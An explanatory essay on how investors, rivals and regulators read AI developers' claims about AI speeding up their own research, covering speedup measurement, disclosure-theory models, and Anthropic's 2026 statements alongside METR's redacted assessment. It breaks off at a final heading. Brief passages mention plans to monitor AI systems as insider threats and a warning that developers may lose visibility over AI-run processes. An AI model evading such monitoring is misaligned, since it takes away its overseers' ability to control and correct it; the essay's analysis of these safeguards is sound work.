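# How investors, rivals and regulators read the same AI speedup claim, and how that shapes what developers disclose

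## What a research speedup claim says and who reads it

Companies that build advanced AI models also use them in their own research and development (R&D) to write code, run experiments and analyze results. A speedup claim is any statement by a developer about how much AI accelerates its own R&D. Several developers published figures on this in 2025 and 2026. Speedup claims appear in blog posts, safety reports and interviews. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also made one in its prospectus, the document in which a company offering shares to the public describes its business and risks.

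The subject belongs to the economics of disclosure, which studies what a well-informed party, usually a firm, chooses to reveal to people who know less. The field's classic models have one audience, typically investors or customers, who always prefer a higher number. Speedup claims fit these models badly because the same claim can both help and hurt the developer. Investors may pay more for a developer whose research is accelerating, while rivals respond by spending more and regulators by asking questions.

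### Three quantities called "speedup"

The share of code that AI writes is the lines or code changes from AI divided by all lines or changes. Productivity uplift is how many times more work a person gets done with AI help. The rate-of-progress multiple is how many times faster a developer's models improve than in an earlier baseline period.

Of these, the share of code written by AI is the easiest to count and probably the least informative. If AI writes 90% of the code, total output may have risen tenfold (people write as much as before and AI adds nine times that amount) or not at all (AI has replaced nine lines in ten). The share also can't exceed 100%, so once it is high it can barely rise, however much output grows. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, puts code per person at Anthropic at 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it,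 and at 8 times that level by the second quarter of 2026. The share was already above one half, so it could not have doubled over the same period.

One company's results for one quarter can support a headline speedup of 8, 2.8 or 1.8, depending on whether the figure refers to code output, researcher productivity or the pace of R&D. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code raises productivity by less than eight times. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI doesn't help with the other half. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, which multiplies inputs after raising each to the power of its share, productivity then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Research also needs computing power for experiments. A formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives labor an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, so R&D runs 2.8^0.55,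 or about 1.8, times as fast.

The middle figure hardly changes (2.75 to 2.91) when Kwa varies how easily code can substitute for other work. The eightfold rise in code output is less certain. If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, true code output has risen only about 4.4 times, and in a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code, the uplift drops to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis. Firms also lose some of the gains in code review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise in proportion. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes.

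The estimated uplift to people's work is much larger when it is inferred from the rate of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's rate-of-progress multiple at about 2. That estimate is loose. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models, according to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

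Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asked how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress in model capability. That progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. AI assistance speeds up only the algorithms, so algorithmic progress has to run roughly 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labor, and if the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, about 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, but it is close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report.

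In Kwa's arithmetic, by contrast, an uplift of only about 3.5 is enough to double the speed of R&D. The weights on labor and compute are nearly the same in both calculations, so the gap comes from the two steps Cotra adds, which account for the separate role of training compute and the depletion of easy ideas. A reader who hears "AI has doubled our pace" without knowing which pace the speaker means could reasonably infer that researchers are either 3.5 or 10 times as productive.

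Direct measurement has not settled how much AI speeds up developers' work. In a METR experiment in the first half of 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR began a new experiment with newer tools that August. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers now refused to work without AI, which probably biases the measured speedup downward. Staff surveys are a poor substitute for such experiments. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, given the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions.

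### Who acts on the number

In disclosure theory, an audience is a group that sees a claim and acts on it in a way that changes the developer's payoff. Four audiences matter most for speedup claims.

| Audience | Likely response to a high figure | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Pay more for shares, lend on better terms | Gain |
| Rivals | Copy methods, spend more; sometimes give up the race | Usually a loss |
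| Regulators | Demand evidence, investigate, add duties | Usually a loss |
| Employees and recruits | Join or stay for the pace and the tools; some worry about safety or their own jobs | Probably a gain, with exceptions |

Anthropic's pitch to investors includes the acceleration of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. On that reading, a high speedup figure is evidence that the plan works.

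Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic was more worried about rivals seeing the details behind the speedup multiple than the multiple itself.

So far, calls for government action are easier to find than government action itself. After METR's assessment, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A company can also bind itself. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, has a threshold that applies when the company observes or expects AI to double its rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that Anthropic declared the threshold met on November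 10, in an amendment to the prospectus. Investors and safety regulators therefore read that determination in the same document.

Developers sometimes want to reach several of these readers at once. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the public, third parties and governments as the intended users of its figures. Even when a developer has only one audience in mind, press coverage brings a public figure to the others too, often in a simpler form. AP (2026) reported METR's estimate as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but omitted that METR had limited the estimate to well-defined tasks.

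### Claims that readers can check

How audiences treat a claim depends on whether they can check it. A verifiable disclosure is a statement that a firm can withhold but cannot falsify, such as an audited account. Cheap talk is a statement that a firm can make freely and that nobody can check at the time. Speedup claims fall between the two. An employee's remark that AI makes the team 12 times faster is close to cheap talk. METR's estimate is closer to verifiable disclosure because outsiders produced it from internal data, though Anthropic limited what METR could see and publish. An auditor could in principle check a claimed share of AI-written code, but the developer still decides what counts as AI-written.

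Truthful disclosure can also hurt a firm, because a rival or other opponent can use what it disclosed. The resulting loss is called a proprietary cost. According to Anthropic, the passages it removed from METR's assessment contained information with a high proprietary cost.

### Why silence should fail

The benchmark result in disclosure theory is that when disclosure is truthful and costless, firms with verifiable information cannot profit from hiding it, and in equilibrium they reveal everything they know. *Voluntary Disclosure and Risk Sharing* (Suijs, 2001) credits this result to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981).

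Suppose a developer's true speedup is 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. The developer knows the value and can prove it or stay silent. Investors are the only audience, and they pay an amount equal to the speedup they expect.

1. If every developer stayed silent, investors would expect the average, 2, and pay 2. A developer at 3 would do better by proving its figure and collecting 3.
2. Once developers at 3 disclose, investors know that a silent developer is at 1 or 2, so they pay 1.5 for silence. A developer at 2 now does better by disclosing.
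3. Only developers at 1 remain. Investors pay 1 for silence, and a developer at 1 gets the same whether it speaks or not.

Economists call this process unraveling. Investors read silence as bad news, so nearly every type of firm ends up disclosing. The argument does not depend on the three values, because in any silent group with more than one type, investors value the best type at less than it is worth, which gives it a reason to disclose.

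This result depends on the assumptions. If disclosure carries a proprietary cost of 0.6, a developer with a true value of 2 nets 1.4 by disclosing, less than the 1.5 it gets by staying silent alongside developers at 1. The nondisclosure set, meaning the true values at which a firm stays silent in equilibrium, can therefore grow from {1} to {1, 2}. Suijs cites Verrecchia (1983), among others, for introducing disclosure costs of this general kind.

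Suijs also points to Dye (1985), who dropped the assumption that the audience knows the firm has information. If half of all developers have never measured their speedup, a silent developer may be one that hasn't measured, worth 2 on average, or one that has and is worth 1. Investors therefore value a silent developer at 1.75, and the developer worth 1 gains by staying silent. Because productivity uplift is hard to measure, investors would often have to believe the excuse "we do not have a reliable figure."

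### A laboratory test

With field data, it is hard to separate these explanations from a simpler one, that audiences don't think about why a firm is silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, a laboratory experiment at Harvard Business School. In their main sessions, 324 subjects, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds in anonymous, changing pairs of a sender and a receiver. In each round, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 with equal probability and showed it to the sender, who could report it truthfully or withhold it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher guesses, whatever the number was.

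The theory predicts that senders report every number above 1 and that receivers guess 1 when they see no report. Senders reported draws of 4 and 5 more than 90% of the time and draws of 3 more than 80% of the time, but they reported a 2 only 44.5% of the time and a 1 only 11.0% of the time. Without feedback, receivers who saw no report guessed about 2.25 on average, so senders did better by hiding a 2. Senders seem to have known this, since their stated beliefs about receivers were accurate on average. Receivers underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or a 3, so they guessed too high when they saw no report.

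When subjects learned the true number after every round and switched roles at random, the average guess after silence fell to 1.9, and play eventually converged on the theoretical prediction. Switching roles without feedback had little effect, and showing subjects summary statistics late in the session did not produce full unraveling either. Professional investors are presumably more suspicious than students, but people who read speedup claims rarely learn the true figure afterward, so their situation is closer to the treatments in which senders gained by staying silent.

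### A second audience

Everything so far assumes that a higher number is better news for the firm. To drop that assumption, let *x* be the speedup that audiences believe after hearing a claim or hearing nothing. The developer's payoff is

Π(*x*) = *I*(*x*) − *R*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)

where *I* is the gain from investors (including cheaper hiring, if recruits respond the same way), *R* is the loss from rivals and *G* is the cost that regulators impose. A public statement gives every audience the same *x*. If the developer can speak to them separately, each term takes its own belief: *I*(*x*_I) − *R*(*x*_R) − *G*(*x*_G). The unraveling example is the special case in which *I*(*x*) = *x* and the other two terms are zero.

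The three developers and the investors are the same as before, but rivals and regulators now together impose a cost of *k*(*x* − 1)², which grows faster than the investors' gain. Each audience responds to the average speedup it expects.

| Believed speedup | Investor gain | Payoff if *k* = 0.4 | Payoff if *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

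With *k* = 0.4, the worst audience belief for the developer is still 1. If audiences take silence to mean 1, developers at 2 and 3 disclose, as before. With *k* = 0.6, the worst belief is 3, so a suspicious audience should take silence as a sign of very fast progress, and the slower developers disclose. In both cases there is also an equilibrium in which no developer discloses. Audiences that hear nothing then expect the average, 2, which gives the developer the highest payoff in the column. Developers at 1 and 3 would lose by disclosing, and a developer at 2 would gain nothing.

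Silence can therefore indicate the slowest developer, the fastest one or an average one, depending on *k* and on what audiences expect. An outsider who does not know how much the developer fears its rivals and regulators cannot tell which. Real reactions may also be less simple than the model assumes. A high figure may deter some rivals and provoke others, and *G* may jump when the believed speedup reaches a trigger, the level at which a regulator or the company's own policy imposes added duties. If the claim is cheap talk, opposed audiences can also make it more believable, because an exaggeration that pleases one of them hurts the developer with another.

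Suijs shows that firms can reveal relatively poor returns and withhold relatively good ones, the reverse of the usual pattern, even when investors are the only audience. In the model, a firm knows its own return but not whether investors will find it high or low next to a competitor's. In one equilibrium, a firm with good returns withholds them because it already attracts money and does not want to risk an unfavorable comparison. A developer that has measured its own speedup but not its rivals' is in a similar position.

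The redactions in METR's assessment show how hard it is to interpret partial disclosure. Mowshowitz took them as a sign that the case for acceleration is stronger than the public evidence suggests. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions concerns only *R*. If the material was alarming, the redactions would also have lowered *G*, though METR's freedom to publish its overall conclusions about risk limits how much bad news they could hide.

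## One company's speedup figure across several documents: Anthropic, August to November 2026

Between August 14 and November 10, 2026, Anthropic described its own speedup in a risk report, several system cards (the safety documents it publishes with new models) and three versions of its prospectus. In August it described an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". By November 10 it had determined that it met a safety threshold set at a factor of 2. METR published its assessment five days before Anthropic announced this in a filing.

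### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

The factor of 2 comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for the safety measures it takes as its models become more capable. Zinner explains that Anthropic can meet the policy's threshold for automated R&D in two ways. It can have a model that could stand in for all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" two years' worth of baseline progress in a single year. The second condition is a rate-of-progress multiple of 2, and Anthropic notes in the policy that doubling researchers' productivity "is not the same idea".

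A doubling is enough only if automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic also has to compare its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.

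The cause of faster AI progress matters because new training methods can apparently nearly double the pace without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, found that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

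Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a revision of this threshold among the policy changes since the February report. METR had objected in May that Anthropic's argument in the February report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The test based on pace covers that case, although METR's objection may not have prompted the revision.

Anthropic does not have to stop its research when it meets the threshold. According to Zinner, it plans at that stage to record critical AI-development activity and use AI to look for threats from insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Anthropic also plans more security research, systematic assessments of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following"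 on its own. In the payoff model, the trigger therefore adds to *G*, but Anthropic chose most of the direct burden itself. Governments could add a larger burden if the announcement leads them to act.

### August: "less than a factor of 2"

The 186-page August risk report covers February to July. Its main readers are people who check whether Anthropic follows its own policy, such as outside evaluators, safety researchers and officials. Anthropic reported that its leading indicators, which should change before finished models do, pointed to an acceleration by a factor of less than 2. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but it believed its models had been "a key factor" in keeping the faster trends going.

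Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated R&D as low. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which interprets the report for security specialists, finds "noticeably less conviction" behind this rating than before. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, so they could no longer show how much better a new model was.

Investors heard about the report the same day from Benzinga, a financial news service. Its story, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), reported that AI assistance had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed.

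Anthropic also gave METR a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

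METR published that calculation in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. METR objected mainly to the public wording, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote its judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

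A reader who knows only that a figure lies between 1 and 2, and considers every value in that range equally likely, will guess 1.5. A reader of the private version would have guessed just under 2. Anthropic's public statement would have been equally accurate whether the true figure was 1.97 or 1.2. In Anthropic's defense, 1.97 came from a single indicator, and given the error ranges METR later published, nobody could have distinguished a true value of 1.97 from one of 2.03.

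### September: system cards and a call to slow down

System cards are mainly for customers and safety researchers who want to know what a particular model can do. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. The company judged that the model was well below the capability of its own researchers and engineers, and that its ability to accelerate internal R&D was "in line with current trends". A customer would learn from this that the model had not changed the trend, but not how fast the trend was.

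Mowshowitz reports that later cards gave numbers, with an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model. These estimates and METR's higher figure of 1.97 for the summer are not a single series, so they don't show that research slowed down. METR took 1.97 from a leading indicator, whereas Mowshowitz treats the 1.7 as an earlier value of the benchmark estimate that METR later put at 1.9.

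On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Chan and Huamani report that he attributed recent advances mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The essay claimed a speedup without giving a number, and its main readers were governments and other developers.

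### The prospectus of October 26 and its first amendment

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. Its main readers are prospective shareholders. Anthropic warns on the cover that the information is incomplete and may change, so amendments are routine. It also states there that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of advanced AI. Investors therefore knew from the start that Anthropic might accept some costs for the sake of safety.

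A prospectus includes risk factors, which describe what could go wrong for the business and its shareholders. Zinner compared versions of one risk factor in Anthropic's prospectus. In October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its rate of development until after the fact. In an amendment on November 2, it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterward, which means the risk had already occurred at least once. In the same amendment, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy.

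### METR's assessment of November 5

Three days later METR published its assessment. The main readers were policymakers and the public, who until then had depended mostly on developers' own accounts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa.

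METR estimated that Anthropic's current pace on well-specified tasks is about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team supported this estimate, but loosely, and would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the historical one.

The public part of the evidence relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. In METR's comparison, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Models that Anthropic never released are dated by when most employees got access, which puts them on the same timeline as public ones.

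That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from alternative assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa notes that, according to METR, most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR's estimate was lower, at 1.4, when it included other developers' models, and it gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also have inflated the ratio.

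Mowshowitz writes that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump when the first Mythos model arrived and no other change in the rate. The newer, unreleased models make a lasting increase more likely. Outsiders who follow product launches could not have seen this, which is a good reason to give METR's estimate more weight than one based on public data.

Still, the published benchmark results can't show whether Anthropic had reached a factor of 2. The main estimate is slightly below 2, but the interval extends above it. METR's judgment of "around twice" also drew on evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish.

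METR's figure of about 80% for AI's share of the acceleration was a best guess. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, so the 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9 figure.

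Even if both central estimates are right, Anthropic's research may be less than twice as fast as it would be without AI:

1. Set the historical pace at 1. The current pace is 2, so the increase is 1.
2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other factors account for 0.2. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2.
3. AI therefore makes research 2 / 1.2, or about 1.67, times as fast as it would otherwise be.

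The policy refers to both the historical pace and the pace expected without AI. If Anthropic must double both, then by METR's central estimates it had doubled the first but not the second. Mowshowitz quotes a less strict reader, Cotra, who works at METR and concluded from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

The assessment also covers what may come next, which matters because Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting a doubling. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

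METR disclosed several facts that bear on its independence. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which developers meter model use). One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the verification, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. These facts give little reason to doubt the 1.9, but they show how much this kind of verification depends on the developer's cooperation.

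### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and of forecasts, including expected metrics for future models.

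Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could help rivals. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, replied in a post on X, which Brinsa quotes from AP. He agreed with much of the assessment and wrote that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He conceded that the redactions made it hard for outsiders to check METR's work, but defended them, saying the missing details had commercial value and might teach competitors to speed up their own research.

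That argument is strongest for algorithmic progress and bottlenecks. A rival that knew which parts of Anthropic's research had sped up, and what was holding back the rest, could better decide where to put its researchers and computing power. The argument seems weaker for the forecasts. A rival learns from a forecast how fast Anthropic expects to move but not necessarily how it will do so, although the rival might also learn how much a certain investment pays off. The forecasts are also the evidence a regulator would most want when Anthropic bases a safety decision on its expectations.

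Anthropic has since given the same reason to a House of Commons committee. On December 4, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted report. White called the redactions a "trade-off" because they made METR's work hard for others to verify.

### The system card of November 9 and the filing of November 10

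Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, states that the company does not think the model has met the automated R&D threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also says the model does not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers. In the second amendment to the prospectus, filed the next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Its stated reasons were its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not the observed performance of current ones.

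Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the company, whose pace of progress depends on a series of models and on what its researchers do with them. If Anthropic expects its next models to double its pace, it has met the threshold under "observe or expect" even if no current model has.

The card also contained older evidence, a summary by METR (2026) of observations it had made by September 23, before it finished its assessment. METR called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D. It referred readers to its later work for a broader view. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

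Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted most of the card's risk judgments but objected to this one because METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times only days earlier. Anthropic's distinction between a model and a company is sound, but the objection has some merit because customers and safety researchers who relied on the card would have missed the more important conclusion. Zinner found no separate announcement of that conclusion in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the card, Anthropic did say that it planned to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration.

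Anthropic warned about the future in the first of the three versions and admitted in the second that it had recognized an earlier acceleration late. In the third, dated November 10, it kept that admission but removed the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." By that version, Anthropic had met the threshold.

In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its use of AI systems "has already been accelerating our research and development". It warns that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind a model is over. It also warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes", which could become hard for any group of humans to understand and control. The filing does not name the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic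 expects, so investors have little basis for deciding how much to raise their estimate of the company's speed.

### New evidence or different incentives

The innocent explanation is that Anthropic answered honestly each time, but the evidence and the questions changed. The August report covered events up to July, and the determination came almost four months after that. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained new models, and adding the latest internal ones raised the benchmark estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. The questions also differed. Anthropic reported on leading indicators in August, on individual models in the system cards, and on its expectations in November. By the arithmetic above, a company could honestly report on the same day that it was moving twice as fast as before and that AI had made it less than twice as fast.

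Anthropic's treatment of METR also fits this explanation. Anthropic gave METR the private report, which METR used to criticize the public one, and let METR publish the criticism. The policy also did not force Anthropic to make its determination when it did on the basis of observed data. Anthropic could have argued that the benchmark evidence was still too uncertain.

However, Anthropic presumably wrote both August versions from the same data, so new evidence does not explain the gap between them. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic thought its central estimate was probably too high, making "less than 2" its best single judgment, and that public summaries often lose some qualifications. The qualification lost here, that the true figure might exceed 2, was probably the most important sentence in the passage for readers checking Anthropic against a threshold of 2.

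The strategic explanation is that Anthropic chose each wording for its effect on the main readers. In August these were people who might demand more of Anthropic if its speedup figure reached 2, and it published a wording that kept the figure below that. In November the main readers were investors. Faster research supports Anthropic's business case with them, and leaving out a known risk could cause legal trouble. The timing also gives this explanation some support. Anthropic must have read METR's text before November 5 to redact it, and on November 2 it added its admission about recognizing an acceleration late. By November 10 METR's estimate was public, so Anthropic had less to gain from a lower figure.

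The simplest form of this explanation has a problem, because Anthropic could not limit each claim to one audience. Benzinga reported the August claim to investors within hours, and safety commentators were discussing the November filing within two days. A developer that wanted to impress investors in August while staying below the threshold would also have done better to publish the 1.97 figure. Anthropic instead used a vague phrase that lowered every reader's estimate.

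A better version of the strategic account assumes that Anthropic sends everyone the same message, but that the weights in its payoff change over time. In August it may have worried most about *G* and *R*, and by November, with a share sale approaching, about *I* and its legal duties to investors. This explains both the vague wording in August and the franker wording in November. The innocent account explains them about equally well, because a company that doesn't trust its own estimate also has reason to be vague.

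Anthropic's dated internal forecasts would be the best evidence for deciding between the two explanations. Under the policy, an expected doubling counts, so if Anthropic already expected one in early August and the policy's other conditions held, it had met the threshold before it published the risk report. If Anthropic first expected a doubling with the models of September and October, the innocent explanation becomes much more likely. It would also help to know which past acceleration Anthropic initially missed and when it noticed.

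Anthropic or METR could also recalculate the August leading indicators with October data. If the indicator behind the 1.97 now stood at 2.5, the evidence would have changed along with the wording. If it were still close to 2, the change would have come from the wording or the forecasts. Drafts of the August report could show whether anyone proposed "about 2" for the public version and why Anthropic decided against it.

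The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied to White the same day, asking for the unredacted report in confidence by December 11. The committee doesn't build AI models, so it couldn't use the report to compete with Anthropic if it kept the material confidential. If Anthropic agrees, that would support its claim that it is worried about rivals. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic might fear a leak or the committee's own reaction.

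## When rivals may enter or speed up

So far, the loss from rivals, *R*, has been a fixed curve that rises with the believed speedup. But this loss depends on whether a rival, after hearing a claim or hearing nothing, decides that competing harder is worth the money. *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) models this decision for one established firm and one potential entrant. The established firm also needs investors, so it has two audiences for anything it discloses.

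### The entry game

The established firm, or incumbent, privately learns whether conditions in its market are favorable. Investors and the potential entrant know only the odds, which economists call the prior. The game then has three steps:

1. The incumbent proves which state it is in or stays silent. It cannot lie.
2. Investors price the incumbent's shares, and the rival decides whether to pay the cost of entry. Both have heard the same thing.
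3. The incumbent earns its profit, either alone or in competition with the entrant.

In Marra's (2001) model, from *The Influence of Proprietary Disclosure Costs on the Decision to Go Public*, an incumbent sells shares to pay for an investment and tries to maximize the cash that ends up with its original shareholders. Favorable news raises the price of the new shares but may attract a rival that unfavorable news might have kept out.

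In the unraveling argument, the firm with the best news discloses first because it wants a higher price. When a rival may enter the market, the firm with the worst news can have the stronger motive to disclose, because the rival enters only if prospects are good (Darrough 1993, *Disclosure Policy and Competition*).

### A worked example

Suppose AI can automate much of AI research in the high state but not in the low state. In the high state the incumbent earns 100 alone or 60 after entry, and the entrant earns 40 before entry costs. In the low state these figures are 50, 30 and 10. Entry costs 25 in either state. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the incumbent maximizes the average of its share price and its profit, and the share price equals the profit investors expect.

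If the incumbent is silent and the rival puts the probability of the high state at *p*, the rival expects to earn 40*p* + 10(1 − *p*). This exceeds 25 when *p* is above 50%.

| Situation | Rival's choice | Payoff in the high state | Payoff in the low state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence in both states, prior 70% | Enters | (51 + 60)/2 = 55.5 | (51 + 30)/2 = 40.5 |
| Silence in both states, prior 30% | Stays out | (65 + 100)/2 = 82.5 | (65 + 50)/2 = 57.5 |
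| Incumbent discloses the state | Enters only in the high state | 60 | 50 |

With a prior of 70%, the rival enters if the incumbent stays silent. An incumbent in the low state therefore does better by proving its state, which keeps the rival out and raises the incumbent's payoff from 40.5 to 50. Audiences then know that a silent incumbent is in the high state, so they learn the state either way.

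With a prior of 30%, the rival stays out if the incumbent is silent, and the incumbent has no reason to disclose in either state. Disclosing would lose it 22.5 in the high state. In the low state it would lose 7.5, because investors price a silent firm at 65, which is more than a low-state firm is worth.

The choice of equal weights affects which incumbent discloses. If the incumbent cared only about its share price, then at a prior of 70% it would stay silent in the low state, because its price would be 51 with silence and 50 with disclosure. An incumbent in the high state would disclose instead, to raise its price from 51 to 60.

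At 30%, the model has other equilibria besides full silence. If audiences take silence as proof of the high state, an incumbent in the low state gets 45 by staying silent and 50 by disclosing, so it discloses. Only high-state incumbents then stay silent, which makes the audiences' belief correct. There is also a partial-disclosure equilibrium, in which the high type is always silent and the low type discloses four times in seven. Half of all silent firms are then in the high state, which leaves the rival indifferent about entering, and it enters half the time. At that rate, silence and disclosure are both worth 50 to the low type, and silence is worth 70 to the high type. Both types do better when neither ever discloses, so full silence is the most likely outcome, although the model does not guarantee it.

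These results match the conditions that Kevin Smith of Stanford gives for the original model in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Smith writes that the incumbent discloses everything when the market's prior is optimistic or entry is relatively cheap, because the entrant will probably come in anyway and the incumbent might as well please its investors. When the prior is pessimistic or entry is expensive, nondisclosure and partial disclosure become possible.

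### What cheaper entry does

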